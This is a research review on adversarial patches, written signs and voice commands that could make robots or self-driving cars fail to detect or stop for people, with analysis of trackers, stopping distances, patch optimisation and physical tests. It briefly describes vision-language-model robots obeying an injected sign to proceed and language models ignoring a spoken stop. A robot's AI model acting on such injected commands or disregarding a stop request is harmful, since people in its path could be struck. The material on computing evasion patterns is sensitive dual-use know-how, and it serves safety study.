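# Can visual patterns or voice commands make a robot ignore a person in its path?

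## How a robot notices a person and comes to a stop

An adversarial attack on a robot deliberately changes what its sensors pick up so that its software reaches a wrong result. The best-known tool is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed in advance that causes a vision model to make an error the attacker has chosen whenever the pattern is in view. Written signs and spoken commands can serve a similar purpose against robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Much of the research concerns self-driving cars, which count as robots here because they too must stop for people.

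Printed patterns can hide people from a detector, the model that marks each object in an image with a class, a box and a confidence score. In the physical tests of *AdvSerial* (2026), the detection rate was 100% for people without a pattern and between about 8% and 36% for people with the study's pattern, depending on how they stood or moved. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports large drops in accuracy across several mainstream detectors.

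Researchers have shown far less often that a complete machine would then drive into the person. The clearest results come from simulated cars, and they are mixed. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with an existing T-shirt pattern and about 82% with the group's improved version. In the group's main test with stop signs, its redesigned patterns often made the car run the sign. Patterns from earlier studies never did, though some of them were very effective against the detector. The steps after detection explain how a pattern can fool the detector without changing the car's behaviour.

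### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a warehouse robot rolls at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, down an aisle where a person is standing. Its camera takes 30 frames a second, so the robot advances 5 cm between frames.

The detector processes each frame first. The software then discards boxes whose confidence scores fall below a set threshold, so an attacker need only push a person's score below it to hide them from the detector. Detectors usually process each frame independently, so a miss in one frame doesn't affect the next.

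The tracker links detections across successive frames and keeps an object on its list through short gaps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common arrangement. The tracker stores a position and velocity for each object, predicts where the object's box should be in the next frame, and matches predictions to new detections by how much the boxes overlap. Each match corrects the stored estimate. The tracker adds a new object after H consecutive detections and removes it after R frames without a match. The recommended values at 30 frames a second were H = 6 and R = 60, so a false detection lasting a tenth of a second has no effect, while a person stays on the list for two seconds after the detector loses them.

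This makes hiding a person much harder than the per-frame figures suggest. If misses were independent, a pattern that defeated the detector in 90% of frames would have about a 0.2% chance (0.9⁶⁰) of defeating it in any given 60 consecutive frames. At 98%, the chance would still be only about 30%. Jia and colleagues therefore say an attacker needs a success rate above 98%.

That number is only a rough guide, because misses are not independent. A pattern that works at one distance and angle will probably still work a thirtieth of a second later. R = 60 is also a generous setting. Wang and colleagues list values of 6 and 5 frames for Apollo and Autoware.AI, two widely used driving systems. With R = 6, a miss rate of 71% gives a 13% chance that any particular six consecutive frames will all be misses, and a vehicle processes many such sets of frames as it approaches.

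An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory. Jia and colleagues altered frames so that the detection box shifted slightly to one side, rather than just disappearing. The tracker accepted the shifted box and calculated a false sideways velocity from it, so the object's stored position drifted away from its real one. Two or three altered frames were enough on average. The experiment used recorded driving clips, so it shows a corrupted track and not a collision, but it does show that the tracker is not a dependable defence.

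The planner then takes the tracked objects, estimates where they are going, and chooses a path and speed that avoid them. A controller turns the chosen speed into motor and brake commands. On many machines the planner also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or radar, and either may keep a person among the tracked objects when the camera has failed. Engineers call this process a closed loop because braking affects the robot's position, which changes the next camera frame.

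### The stopping distance

A robot cannot halt at the instant a person appears on the planner's list. If it travels at speed v, takes a reaction time t before the brakes act, and then slows at a constant rate a, it covers the distance

d = vt + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance travelled before braking starts, and the second is the distance travelled while braking. For the warehouse robot, with v = 1.5 m/s, t = 0.3 s and a = 1 m/s², the terms are 0.45 m and 1.125 m, for a total of 1.575 m. The reaction time has to cover every step described above. When a person steps out from behind a shelf, a tracker that waits for six detections uses 0.2 s of the 0.3 s.

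If the robot first detects a person inside 1.575 m, braking can soften the collision but cannot prevent it. The person must therefore be on the tracker's list before the robot gets that close. If the tracker keeps a person on the list for two seconds after the last detection, the robot travels 3 m in that time, so a person detected at any point closer than about 4.6 m will still be on the list at the last chance to brake. If the tracker drops the person after six frames, that distance shrinks to about 1.9 m. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends heavily on how long the tracker keeps people on its list, which is set independently of the pattern.

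Speed matters even more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Wang and colleagues give a braking distance of around 20 m for a car at 35 mph. To make a car at that speed hit a pedestrian, a pattern has to work from far away, where it fills few pixels but the detector also has little detail to work with.

### Four ways of stopping

The planner's decision to brake is only one way a robot can stop, and patterns designed to fool detectors target this one. Ordinary software makes the decision using the list of objects it receives, so errors in the list can make the decision wrong.

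A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically when it detects something too close. The sensor is usually a light curtain or a laser scanner, and these scanners respond to an obstacle without classifying it as a person. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes one scheme in which the robot slows as a worker approaches and halts before contact. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, calls its version a safeguard stop. The arm makes a controlled stop with its drives still powered, so work can resume once the area is clear.

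A person has to trigger an emergency stop by pressing a button on a dedicated circuit. On the same company's arms, this brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts drive power. According to the OPC Foundation, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires at least one emergency stop function and at least one protective stop function. The button does not replace the scanner, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. An industrial robot manual, ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and warns against using it in place of safeguarding.

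Engineers call these two circuits safety-rated when they have designed and assessed them to a stated reliability under a machinery-safety standard. For example, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists a dangerous-failure rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for its protective stop, or about one dangerous failure in 5.6 million hours. Published figures for person detectors are based on hits and misses on images, and nobody can convert them into failures per hour without knowing what the robot will encounter.

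A person can also ask the robot to stop. A microphone picks up the word, a speech recogniser turns it into text, and another program has to act on the text. If that program is a language model, the request has no special authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, describes an instruction as one factor among others in what the model does, however firmly someone phrases it. Conventional software around the model, however, can impose a halt whatever the model produces. A person shouting "stop" may not be able to tell whether the robot matches the word directly to a halt command or passes the sentence to a language model.

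### Three failures that look alike

A robot may fail to stop for someone for at least three different reasons, and research on attacks often doesn't distinguish between them.

The robot may fail to detect the person, which is what a hiding pattern is designed to cause. The planner then works correctly, but its list of detected objects doesn't include the person. A protective stop based on a laser scanner can still halt the robot.

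A robot may detect a person and still not stop, because another input overrules the stop. For example, a robot run by a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may describe the person correctly and then follow a written sign telling it to proceed. A better detector would not help here. The survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversarial inputs, which corrupt a model's predictions, from injected commands, spoken or written, which affect what the machine is told to do.

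A spoken request to stop may also fail. Noise may drown out the word, the speech recogniser may mistake it for another, or a language model may receive it correctly but ignore it. The last failure needs a different fix from the other two, because a better microphone wouldn't help. None of these failures shows whether the robot's cameras work.

### What a success rate measures

Studies of attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Goals vary so much that the rate means little unless the goal is known. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), an attack succeeded if a simulated car came to a full stop for a stop sign that did not exist. A disguised pattern on one pedestrian's shirt biased the detector as intended but did not stop the car in any of ten runs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half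 the pattern and walking along with the car, stopped it in up to half the runs. These results help show how errors spread through a vehicle, but they measure needless stops, while the danger at issue here is a robot failing to stop for a person.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving software, classed two thirds of them as white-box. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also distinguish knowing the model from knowing the system, since an attacker may have every parameter of the detector without knowing how long the tracker keeps an object in memory. An attack transfers when it works on a model or scene it wasn't computed for. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) follows a common procedure,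 computing the pattern with full knowledge of one person detector and then testing it on others. Transfer can fail even between two copies of the same detector. Wang and colleagues printed stop signs from images that an earlier team had supplied for the Faster R-CNN detector, tested them on another copy of it, and got an average success rate of 5.2%. They suspected that the two copies had been trained differently.

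Physical access also matters, though studies discuss it less. The attacker in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* wears the pattern to evade a surveillance camera. Someone who wanted a robot to hit another person would have to put the pattern on the victim or place it where the robot's camera sees both the pattern and the victim.

The most important distinction is between component tests, which examine one model alone, such as a detector on recorded frames, and closed-loop tests, in which the model's output moves the machine and so changes what the model receives next. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a component test in which experimenters fixed an A4 print to a standing person's chest and filmed from a car as it approached. A small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the person continuously for more than two seconds over the last four metres,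 though it had found the same person reliably when the sheet was blank. The detector was not controlling the car, so the test does not show that the pattern would cause a collision. A tracker, a planner or a second sensor might have changed the outcome.

For years, most studies did not run closed-loop tests, which measure how the whole vehicle behaves. *SoK*, a survey covering work up to early 2022, found such tests in only 25.4% of the works it covered, and in 7.4% of those on camera object detection. This is partly because of cost, as the survey lists a suitable real vehicle at about $250,000.

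A pattern's average success rate against a detector does not reliably predict whether a vehicle will fail to stop, as experiments with stop signs show. Wang and colleagues measured how often detectors missed printed signs at each distance on a real road, then removed detections at those rates in a simulator. One existing pattern had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector but caused no violations in ten runs at 25 mph. A redesigned pattern, tested on a different detector, averaged 70.4% and caused violations in four of ten runs at the same speed. Although the averages were almost equal, the redesigned pattern succeeded 65.6% of the time over the distances that decide whether the car can still stop, compared with 33.1% for the existing one.

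Even closed-loop results depend on the test conditions. With the YOLOv3 detector, the existing T-shirt pattern led to no pedestrian collisions at 25 mph but to collisions in eight of ten runs at 35 mph, with only the speed changed. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s is much slower than the car in either test, and the distances that matter for it are a few metres, where the evidence conflicts. The same T-shirt pattern hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 36% of frames at four to five metres and in 7% at five to ten, while the A4 print hid its wearer from YOLOv4-tiny throughout the approach.

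## How a pattern is computed to hide a person from a detector

A detector generates far more candidate boxes than it reports. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes this process in YOLOv2, an older detector that many patch studies attack. YOLOv2 divides the image into cells 32 pixels square and makes five predictions per cell. An image 416 pixels square therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, most of them on background.

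Each candidate box has a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) and a score for each class, such as person or car. Multiplying the objectness score by the person score gives the confidence that the box contains a person. Several boxes around the same person usually pass the confidence threshold, typically about 0.5, so a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

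A pattern can interfere with a detector's scores, the positions of its boxes or its removal of duplicate boxes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes an attack on all three at once, on the grounds that these parts can compensate for one another.

For a robot, though, a misplaced box is very different from a missing one. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* shows images in which an existing pattern broke one box into several, or left a box around only part of the body. The usual measure of detection accuracy fell almost to zero, but the detector still found some part of every person, so a vehicle would have had reason to brake. When the researchers tried to shift the boxes without lowering the scores, they did not hide a person in any image.

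Some patterns remove the box altogether. In rendered images, the *AdvSerial* pattern had the same 89.71% success rate against YOLOv2 whether a detection had to overlap the person's true box by 10% or 50% to count. If the pattern had mainly shifted boxes, the 10% rule would have counted many of them as detections.

### The objective

To compute a pattern, researchers keep the detector fixed and adjust the pattern's pixels until the person score falls. In simplified form, they look for the pattern P that minimises

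E[S(x, T(P))] + αV(P) + βC(P).

x is an image of a person, and T(P) is the pattern P after a random change of size, angle and light. S is the score the detector gives the person when the altered pattern is in the image, and E is the average over many images and random changes. V is a penalty for roughness, C is one for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and α and β are the weights of these penalties.

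The search usually starts from random pixels. At each step, the software calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels to lower it. Training a model uses the same calculation, but adjusts the model's parameters instead of the image. Because the calculation depends on those parameters, the basic method needs white-box access to at least one detector.

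Researchers call this averaging over random changes "expectation over transformation". Without it, the search could produce a pattern that works only at one size and brightness, which no printed sheet would reproduce. *DePatch* (2024) lists rotation, contrast, brightness and added noise among the usual changes. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) also averages over images of different people, so that one pattern can work for many wearers. Its method can include several detectors in the same calculation.

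This averaging prepares a pattern only for the variations the researchers included. Thys and colleagues always placed their pattern at the centre of the person's box during the search. When it later failed to hide someone, it was usually off-centre, and where people held the printed version seemed to matter a good deal. *AdvSerial* also includes folds and swinging limbs in the average by rendering the pattern on the clothes of a moving three-dimensional figure.

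The roughness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours broad areas of colour over fine speckle. Blur and distance destroy fine detail first, so a smooth pattern loses less. The colour penalty measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest one on a list of printable colours. Both penalties make the pattern somewhat less effective on a screen so that more of its effect survives printing and filming.

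The choice of score to minimise also affects how well the pattern works. Thys and colleagues added patterns digitally to test images and found that the detector still picked out 26% of people when the pattern was computed to minimise objectness, 78% when it was computed to minimise the person score alone, and 87% when it was random noise. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as some other object, and one pattern based partly on class scores came to resemble a teddy bear. A robot that avoids every object, whatever its class, would still stop for a person misclassified in this way.

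### What an average score hides

Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and a researcher tests two patterns in the same three views. The person scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 with pattern A, and 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 with pattern B. Both sets average 0.533, so the patterns are equally good under the objective, but the detector finds the person in one view with pattern A and in all three with pattern B.

The ranking depends on the threshold. At 0.6, pattern B hides the person in every view, while pattern A fails in one. An attacker who doesn't know the robot's threshold can't tell from the averages which pattern to print. A pattern with a lower average score can also lead to more detections. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.43 but produce one detection, while three scores of 0.49 produce none.

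The same problem arises within a single image. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* minimises the mean confidence of all the boxes labelled as a person. That mean can fall while one box stays at 0.9, which is enough for the detector to report a person. Thys and colleagues avoid this by minimising the highest score in the image.

Averages also discard the order of detections and misses, but the stop-sign tests showed that misses matter most over the distances that decide whether a vehicle can stop in time. *AdvSerial* partly addresses this by adding a term that penalizes a detection more heavily the longer the run of misses it interrupts. At a simulated road junction, YOLOv2's longest run of misses had a median length of about 11 frames. That is long enough for a tracker with a six-frame memory to drop the person, but not for one that keeps people on its list for 60 frames.

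*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* uses a stricter measure, counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. However, it counts an image as a success if even one person in it is hidden, so a crowded scene gives the attacker more chances than an aisle with one person.

### Why such patterns exist

Random noise of the same size has little effect, so the trained model must respond to particular arrangements of pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this happens because many small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by a small amount ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 10,000 inputs,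 weights of magnitude 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the sum rises by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.1.

The group argued that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly around any given image. As evidence, they built a one-step attack based on that assumption, and it made one network misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. The errors also persisted when the size of the change in the chosen direction varied widely, which would be surprising if they came from rare, isolated blind spots.

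*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the strict version of the argument requires an image and its altered copy to lie on the same piece. The test ruled this version out, because the two images lay on different pieces, with more joins in the direction of the attack than in random directions. A looser version may still hold, since a function's output can increase fairly steadily across many joins. The argument is weaker still for patches, because they change a small area by a large amount and a straight-line approximation gets less reliable with distance.

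Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a model for using anything in an image that predicts the right label, including faint regularities that people don't notice. On this view, these regularities carry real information about the label, but an attacker can make some of them indicate the wrong label by changing the image slightly.

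In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing model assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. If the alterations were meaningless, a new model trained only on these images should have learned nothing useful. But when the wrong labels were random, the new model correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images on a ten-class task, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

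This is good evidence that some attacks use predictive features, but it doesn't show that all of them do. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated attacks that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", their term for blind spots in one particular copy of a model. They made one set of attacks in the standard way and another designed not to work on other copies, then applied ordinary crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to both. About 95% of the standard attacks still produced the intended error, while the model labelled about 86% of the others correctly again.

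The experiment didn't test patches, but if they behave the same way, expectation over transformation would tend to remove the bugs and leave patterns based on predictive features. People may also be able to perceive such features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them.

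Both explanations are based on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Detectors are also vulnerable because they rely on context. Fast detectors process the whole image in one pass, so the surroundings can influence the score of any box. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a computed patch in the corner of each image, where it covered under 6% of the area and touched no object of the target class. YOLOv2's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 76% to 55%. White patches and random noise had no such effect. Training the detector to depend less on context made it more resistant, which supports the explanation that reliance on context makes detectors vulnerable.

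This matters for robots because it means the pattern need not be on the person. However, the corner patch was added digitally at a fixed position, and the detector still found many objects. A poster on a warehouse wall would appear to change size and angle as the robot moved.

Direct evidence about people wearing patterns is more limited. *AdvSerial* compared YOLOv5's internal features for 525 photographs with its pattern and 525 without. The pattern shifted the features in a consistent direction instead of scattering them. This fits the idea that the pattern suppresses whatever the detector uses to recognise a person, but the comparison doesn't identify what that is.

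### Why patterns transfer, and why they often do not

An attacker who can't inspect a robot's detector has to compute the pattern on another model and rely on it transferring to the robot's. Both general theories predict that this will sometimes work. In the linear account, models trained for the same task learn similar weights, and a pattern only has to point in roughly the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a much simpler, nearly linear model both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

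Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared features and tested this with five model designs. The original attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the seemingly mislabelled images, as one would expect if the attacks worked through features that some designs pick up more readily than others.

A pattern computed on one detector is less likely to work on another that relies on different features or combines them differently, because the two have less in common for the pattern to exploit. *IAP* (2025) found that transfer between classifiers depended on how similar their designs were and on their relative sizes. Among person detectors, the *AdvSerial* pattern computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLOv2. Patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.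 Elsewhere, the same paper reports success rates of 77% to 79% for its YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Patterns computed on D-DETR, a detector with a transformer design, succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against D-DETR. A pattern computed on one YOLO version may not work well on another. With a pattern computed on YOLOv2, YOLOv8 still found 64% of people and YOLOv12 found 92%.

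*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* reports stronger transfer, including between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. But it measures success by the drop in mean average precision, which can fall sharply even when a box still contains part of the person. A patch made for a different task may have little effect. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches computed for image classifiers lowered the precision of five detectors by only three to four points. Adding image noise lowered it much more, but the comparison has no result for noise alone, so it can't show how much the patch contributed.

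A pattern can also fail to transfer when the camera's resolution differs. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* notes that patterns computed on images about 600 pixels across work poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, where people fill a smaller part of the frame. A pattern can fail even on another detector of the same design. The printed stop signs that failed on a second copy of Faster R-CNN may have exploited a weakness specific to the original copy, though a difference in training could also explain the failure.

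### The unknown robot

None of these theories gives a success rate for an unfamiliar robot in an uncontrolled place. The objective averages over conditions that the attacker chose, and the robot will meet a different mixture. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of frames when the person faces the camera in good light, and in 10% of frames otherwise. It would hide the wearer in 74% of all frames at a site where 80% are taken in the favourable conditions, but in only 26% at a site where 20% are.

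An outsider usually doesn't know the mixture of conditions or the rate in each one, and may not know the detector, its threshold or the resolution of its images. Theory can explain why a weakness is likely to exist and why another model may share it, but it can't supply the missing numbers. Proofs of robustness apply only to a stated model and kind of attack.

The uncertainty affects the robot's manufacturer as well as the attacker. A published pattern may fail against a robot only because it was computed for a different detector. A pattern computed for the robot's own detector could still work, so testing with published patterns can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out.

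## Tests of printed patterns on human detectors

Many research groups have printed patterns, put them on people and counted how often a detector missed the wearer. These component tests provide miss rates that theory can't, but each rate applies only to the detector, recordings and rule for counting a miss used in that test.

### From a cardboard sheet to whole outfits

In 2019, Thys and colleagues made a pattern about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of their body. Their best-known result, that the detector YOLOv2 found only 26% of people, comes from patterns added digitally to photographs. They treated YOLOv2's own detections without a pattern as the correct answers, so its score without one was 100% by definition. They also filmed people holding the printed pattern and judged that it worked quite well, but they published no count of frames or people.

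Later groups retested this pattern, and their results depended heavily on the images and the detector. On the same collection of photographs, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports an average precision for YOLOv2 of 25% with the pattern and 92% with random noise. With the pattern, average precision fell to about 34% for the two smallest versions of YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, but only to between 74% and 81% for the three largest. Random noise alone lowered those three to between 86% and 97%.

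The drop was much smaller on other images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* applied the pattern to eight other image collections, seven of them driving scenes, and counted the images in which at least one person had no box at all. With YOLOv2, the detector the pattern was made for, this happened in 22% of images with the pattern and 16% with random noise. The pattern probably had less effect because people in driving scenes fill less of the frame, and because this count ignores boxes that only shift or break up.

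Adversarial T-shirts followed in 2020. Cloth bends, so their designers simulated its deformation while computing the pattern. They measured success as the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* argues that this measure is poorly suited to comparing patterns because pose, light and position also change between recordings. According to Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the T-shirt works only from the front. In the re-test on the eight collections, it hid at least one person from YOLOv5 in 30% of images, compared with 22% for noise. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 45% and 23%.

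Designers then covered whole garments with a pattern so that a camera would see it from any side. One such texture scored 28% against YOLOv5 in the same re-test, slightly below the T-shirt. The re-test put full garments at a disadvantage because the researchers pasted every pattern onto people as a flat patch instead of covering the body with it.

Newer garments have done better in physical tests. The clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) hid its wearer more than 90% of the time at most angles around a full circle, while the effectiveness of an earlier camouflage design varied widely with angle. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which suggests that a busy print alone is not enough to hide people. Printed clothing filmed outdoors for *VFACamou* (2026) also remained effective as the wearer's pose, angle and distance changed.

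### Three recent tests of patches

Three studies published between August 2025 and April 2026 tested flat patches in front of a camera. Their set-ups differ too much to rank their results.

| Study | Detector in the physical test | Subjects and setting | Distance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* | YOLOv4-tiny (2020) | One person standing on a road | 20 m to contact | Blank sheet |
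| *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* | YOLOv2 (2017) | Six cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory, then real people | 2 to 9 m for the cut-outs | Blank screen and random noise |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* | Not stated | An unstated number of volunteers, indoors | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | No patch |

In one test, an A4 print hid a person from YOLOv4-tiny over the last four metres of a car's approach. The researchers filmed with a phone inside the car at about 7 km/h, and the detector missed the person for up to 69 frames in a row, or 2.30 seconds. When they repeated the approach with three older patterns, the one from Thys and colleagues produced a run of 12 missed frames, and the other two produced runs of five and nine.

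At 7 km/h, a car covers about 4.5 m in 2.30 seconds. In these runs, a tracker with the six-frame memory described earlier would have dropped the person when the car was still about 4 m away. A tracker with the 60-frame memory would have kept the person on its list until the car was about 0.6 m away, giving the planner plenty of time to brake. None of the older patterns would have outlasted the 60-frame memory, and one would not have outlasted even the six-frame one.

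The test was small, with one person standing still and facing the camera, and the paper mentions no repeat runs. The blank sheet shows that covering the chest was not the cause, but it doesn't show whether any busy print would have had some effect. The older patterns partly address this, since they are also busy prints and their runs of misses were much shorter.

The November 2025 study of clustered patches has better controls but is further from everyday conditions. The researchers put a flat screen in front of life-sized cut-outs, so they could switch patterns without moving anything else. They averaged the detector's highest score in each frame, and their patterns usually lowered this average more than the 2019 pattern did across the distances and angles they tried. However, a screen emits its own light and never creases, and an average score doesn't show how many times the detector missed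 a cut-out.

The same group then tried its pattern and the 2019 one on real people who turned, shifted the pattern or stretched out their limbs. Both patterns failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions. The group also physically tested its pattern on detectors for which it had not computed the pattern, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". This statement is more informative than many success rates because studies seldom mention failed physical transfers.

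In the April 2026 study, volunteers wore a print 24 cm square at three distances and three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. The success rates, which appear only in a chart, were highest at 1 to 1.5 m and when the wearer faced the camera. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error. For example, 18 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 99%.

All three distances also lie within the 1.6 m that the warehouse robot in the earlier example needs to stop. The robot should already be braking at that range, so its detector needs to find the person from further away. The test compared the patch only with no patch, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hanging a large sheet over the torso at close range.

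That second effect can be substantial. Random noise hid about 13% of people in the tests by Thys and colleagues. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks*, at least one person went undetected in 16% to 23% of images with a noise patch, depending on the detector. Without a noise-patch control, a good part of a measured success rate may come from the covering alone.

### Distance, angle, light and cloth

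Most patterns weaken with distance. In the cut-out tests, the effect tended to fade between 2 and 9 metres, though with large unexplained spikes. The detector's confidence in the cut-outs behind a blank screen also fell as the camera moved away, so some misses at long range would happen without any pattern. On a real road, Wang and colleagues' T-shirt pattern lost most of its effect on YOLOv5 beyond 5 metres. Patterns can also be less effective very close to the camera. The April 2026 results were weaker at 0.5 metres than at 1 metre.

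Angle has a less regular effect. Zhu and colleagues put the useful range of flat patterns at roughly 50° to either side. In the cut-out tests, patterns sometimes still worked at 45°, despite being narrowed and distorted in the camera image, and sometimes failed at smaller angles.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh did the most careful work on lighting, in *Breaking the Illusion*. They printed a patch that other researchers had designed to suppress every detection in a scene, and set it among household objects and a picture of a person. They changed one condition at a time, in the room and digitally, and measured the accuracy of YOLOv3, a detector from 2018.

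Larger patches suppressed more detections. Turning the patch by up to 40° about two of its axes made little difference, but turning it by more than 20° about the third removed the effect. Dimming the room also made little difference, but the printed patch stopped working when the light was bright enough to overexpose the image. The digital copy worked at every brightness.

Coloured light produced the largest gap between the digital and physical tests. YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.14 when the researchers changed the hue digitally and 0.40 when they used a coloured lamp, so the patch was much weaker in the room. This happened even though they had tuned the digital version to match the lamp as closely as possible. The search for a pattern relies on digital changes of this kind, so it may optimise the pattern for lighting that doesn't occur in real rooms.

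Schack and colleagues repeated the lighting tests with a second camera to check that the results did not depend on one device. The car test used a single phone, so it can't show whether its result would hold with a robot's camera, which may have a different lens, exposure control and resolution.

None of these studies varied the folds in a garment while keeping everything else fixed. In the physical tests of *AdvSerial*, the detection rate varied with how people stood or moved, but folds, pose and angle all changed together.

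### Newer detectors and independent checks

YOLOv2 is about nine years old but remains the usual target because it allows comparison with earlier work. Results on newer detectors are mixed. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks*, a pattern computed on YOLOv2 and added to images digitally hid at least one person from YOLOv8 (2023) in 38% of images, from YOLO11 (2024) in 45%, and from RT-DETRv2 (2024), which has a transformer design, in 42%. The paper does not report how often noise alone hides people from these three detectors. If noise affects them about as much as it affects the older detectors, the pattern itself accounts for perhaps 15 to 30 percentage points. The *AdvSerial* pattern computed on YOLOv2 hid very few people from the even newer YOLOv12.

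A detector's size may matter as much as its age. The 2019 pattern transferred well to the small versions of YOLOv5 and poorly to the large ones. The YOLOv2 pattern from the driving study hid a person from YOLOv4-tiny in 51% of images, compared with 23% for noise, and from the full YOLOv4 in 31%, compared with 18% for noise. Small versions run faster and use less power, which makes them attractive for battery-powered robots, so tests on large detectors may understate the risk to these robots.

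Independent replication is scarce, and none of the studies discussed here repeats an earlier physical test on people with the same pattern, detector and conditions. Groups often re-test older patterns, but usually to show that their own is better, so they have little reason to make the older one perform as well as it can. Schack and colleagues had no pattern of their own to promote, but their scene contained no live people.

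Even digital re-tests of the 2019 method are hard to reconcile. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* reports a mean average precision of 13% for YOLOv5, far below the 33% to 81% in the clustered-patch study. The researchers probably recomputed the pattern for each detector, because their figures for their own method in that comparison come from patterns computed on the detector under test. The paper's transfer results also need caution because its text and main table are inconsistent about which axis shows the detector under attack.

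### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it can detect people in the dark. Printed colours barely show up on it, so a pattern made for an ordinary camera doesn't work against it. Researchers attack thermal detectors by using heaters, cold patches or insulation to change how warm parts of the body appear.

Zhu and colleagues put insulating squares inside clothing, where they appear dark in thermal images while the outfit looks ordinary to the eye. They computed the squares' positions on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, using thermal photographs taken indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. Against YOLOv9, a detector from 2024, the clothing succeeded 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors. Squares in random positions succeeded 27% and 23% of the time, so the arrangement accounts for more than 50 percentage points of the effect. This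 is among the best-controlled results on a recent detector.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes wearable cold patches that use smooth curved shapes instead of fine texture. The researchers tested the patches digitally on nine pedestrian detectors. In physical experiments, the patches had a 93% success rate.

A thermal camera can reasonably be expected to detect a person whom an ink-only pattern hides from an ordinary camera. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead researcher as the work on insulated clothing, describes clothing designed to defeat both cameras at once. Some areas carry a printed pattern, and others carry a thin metal film that looks cold to the thermal camera.

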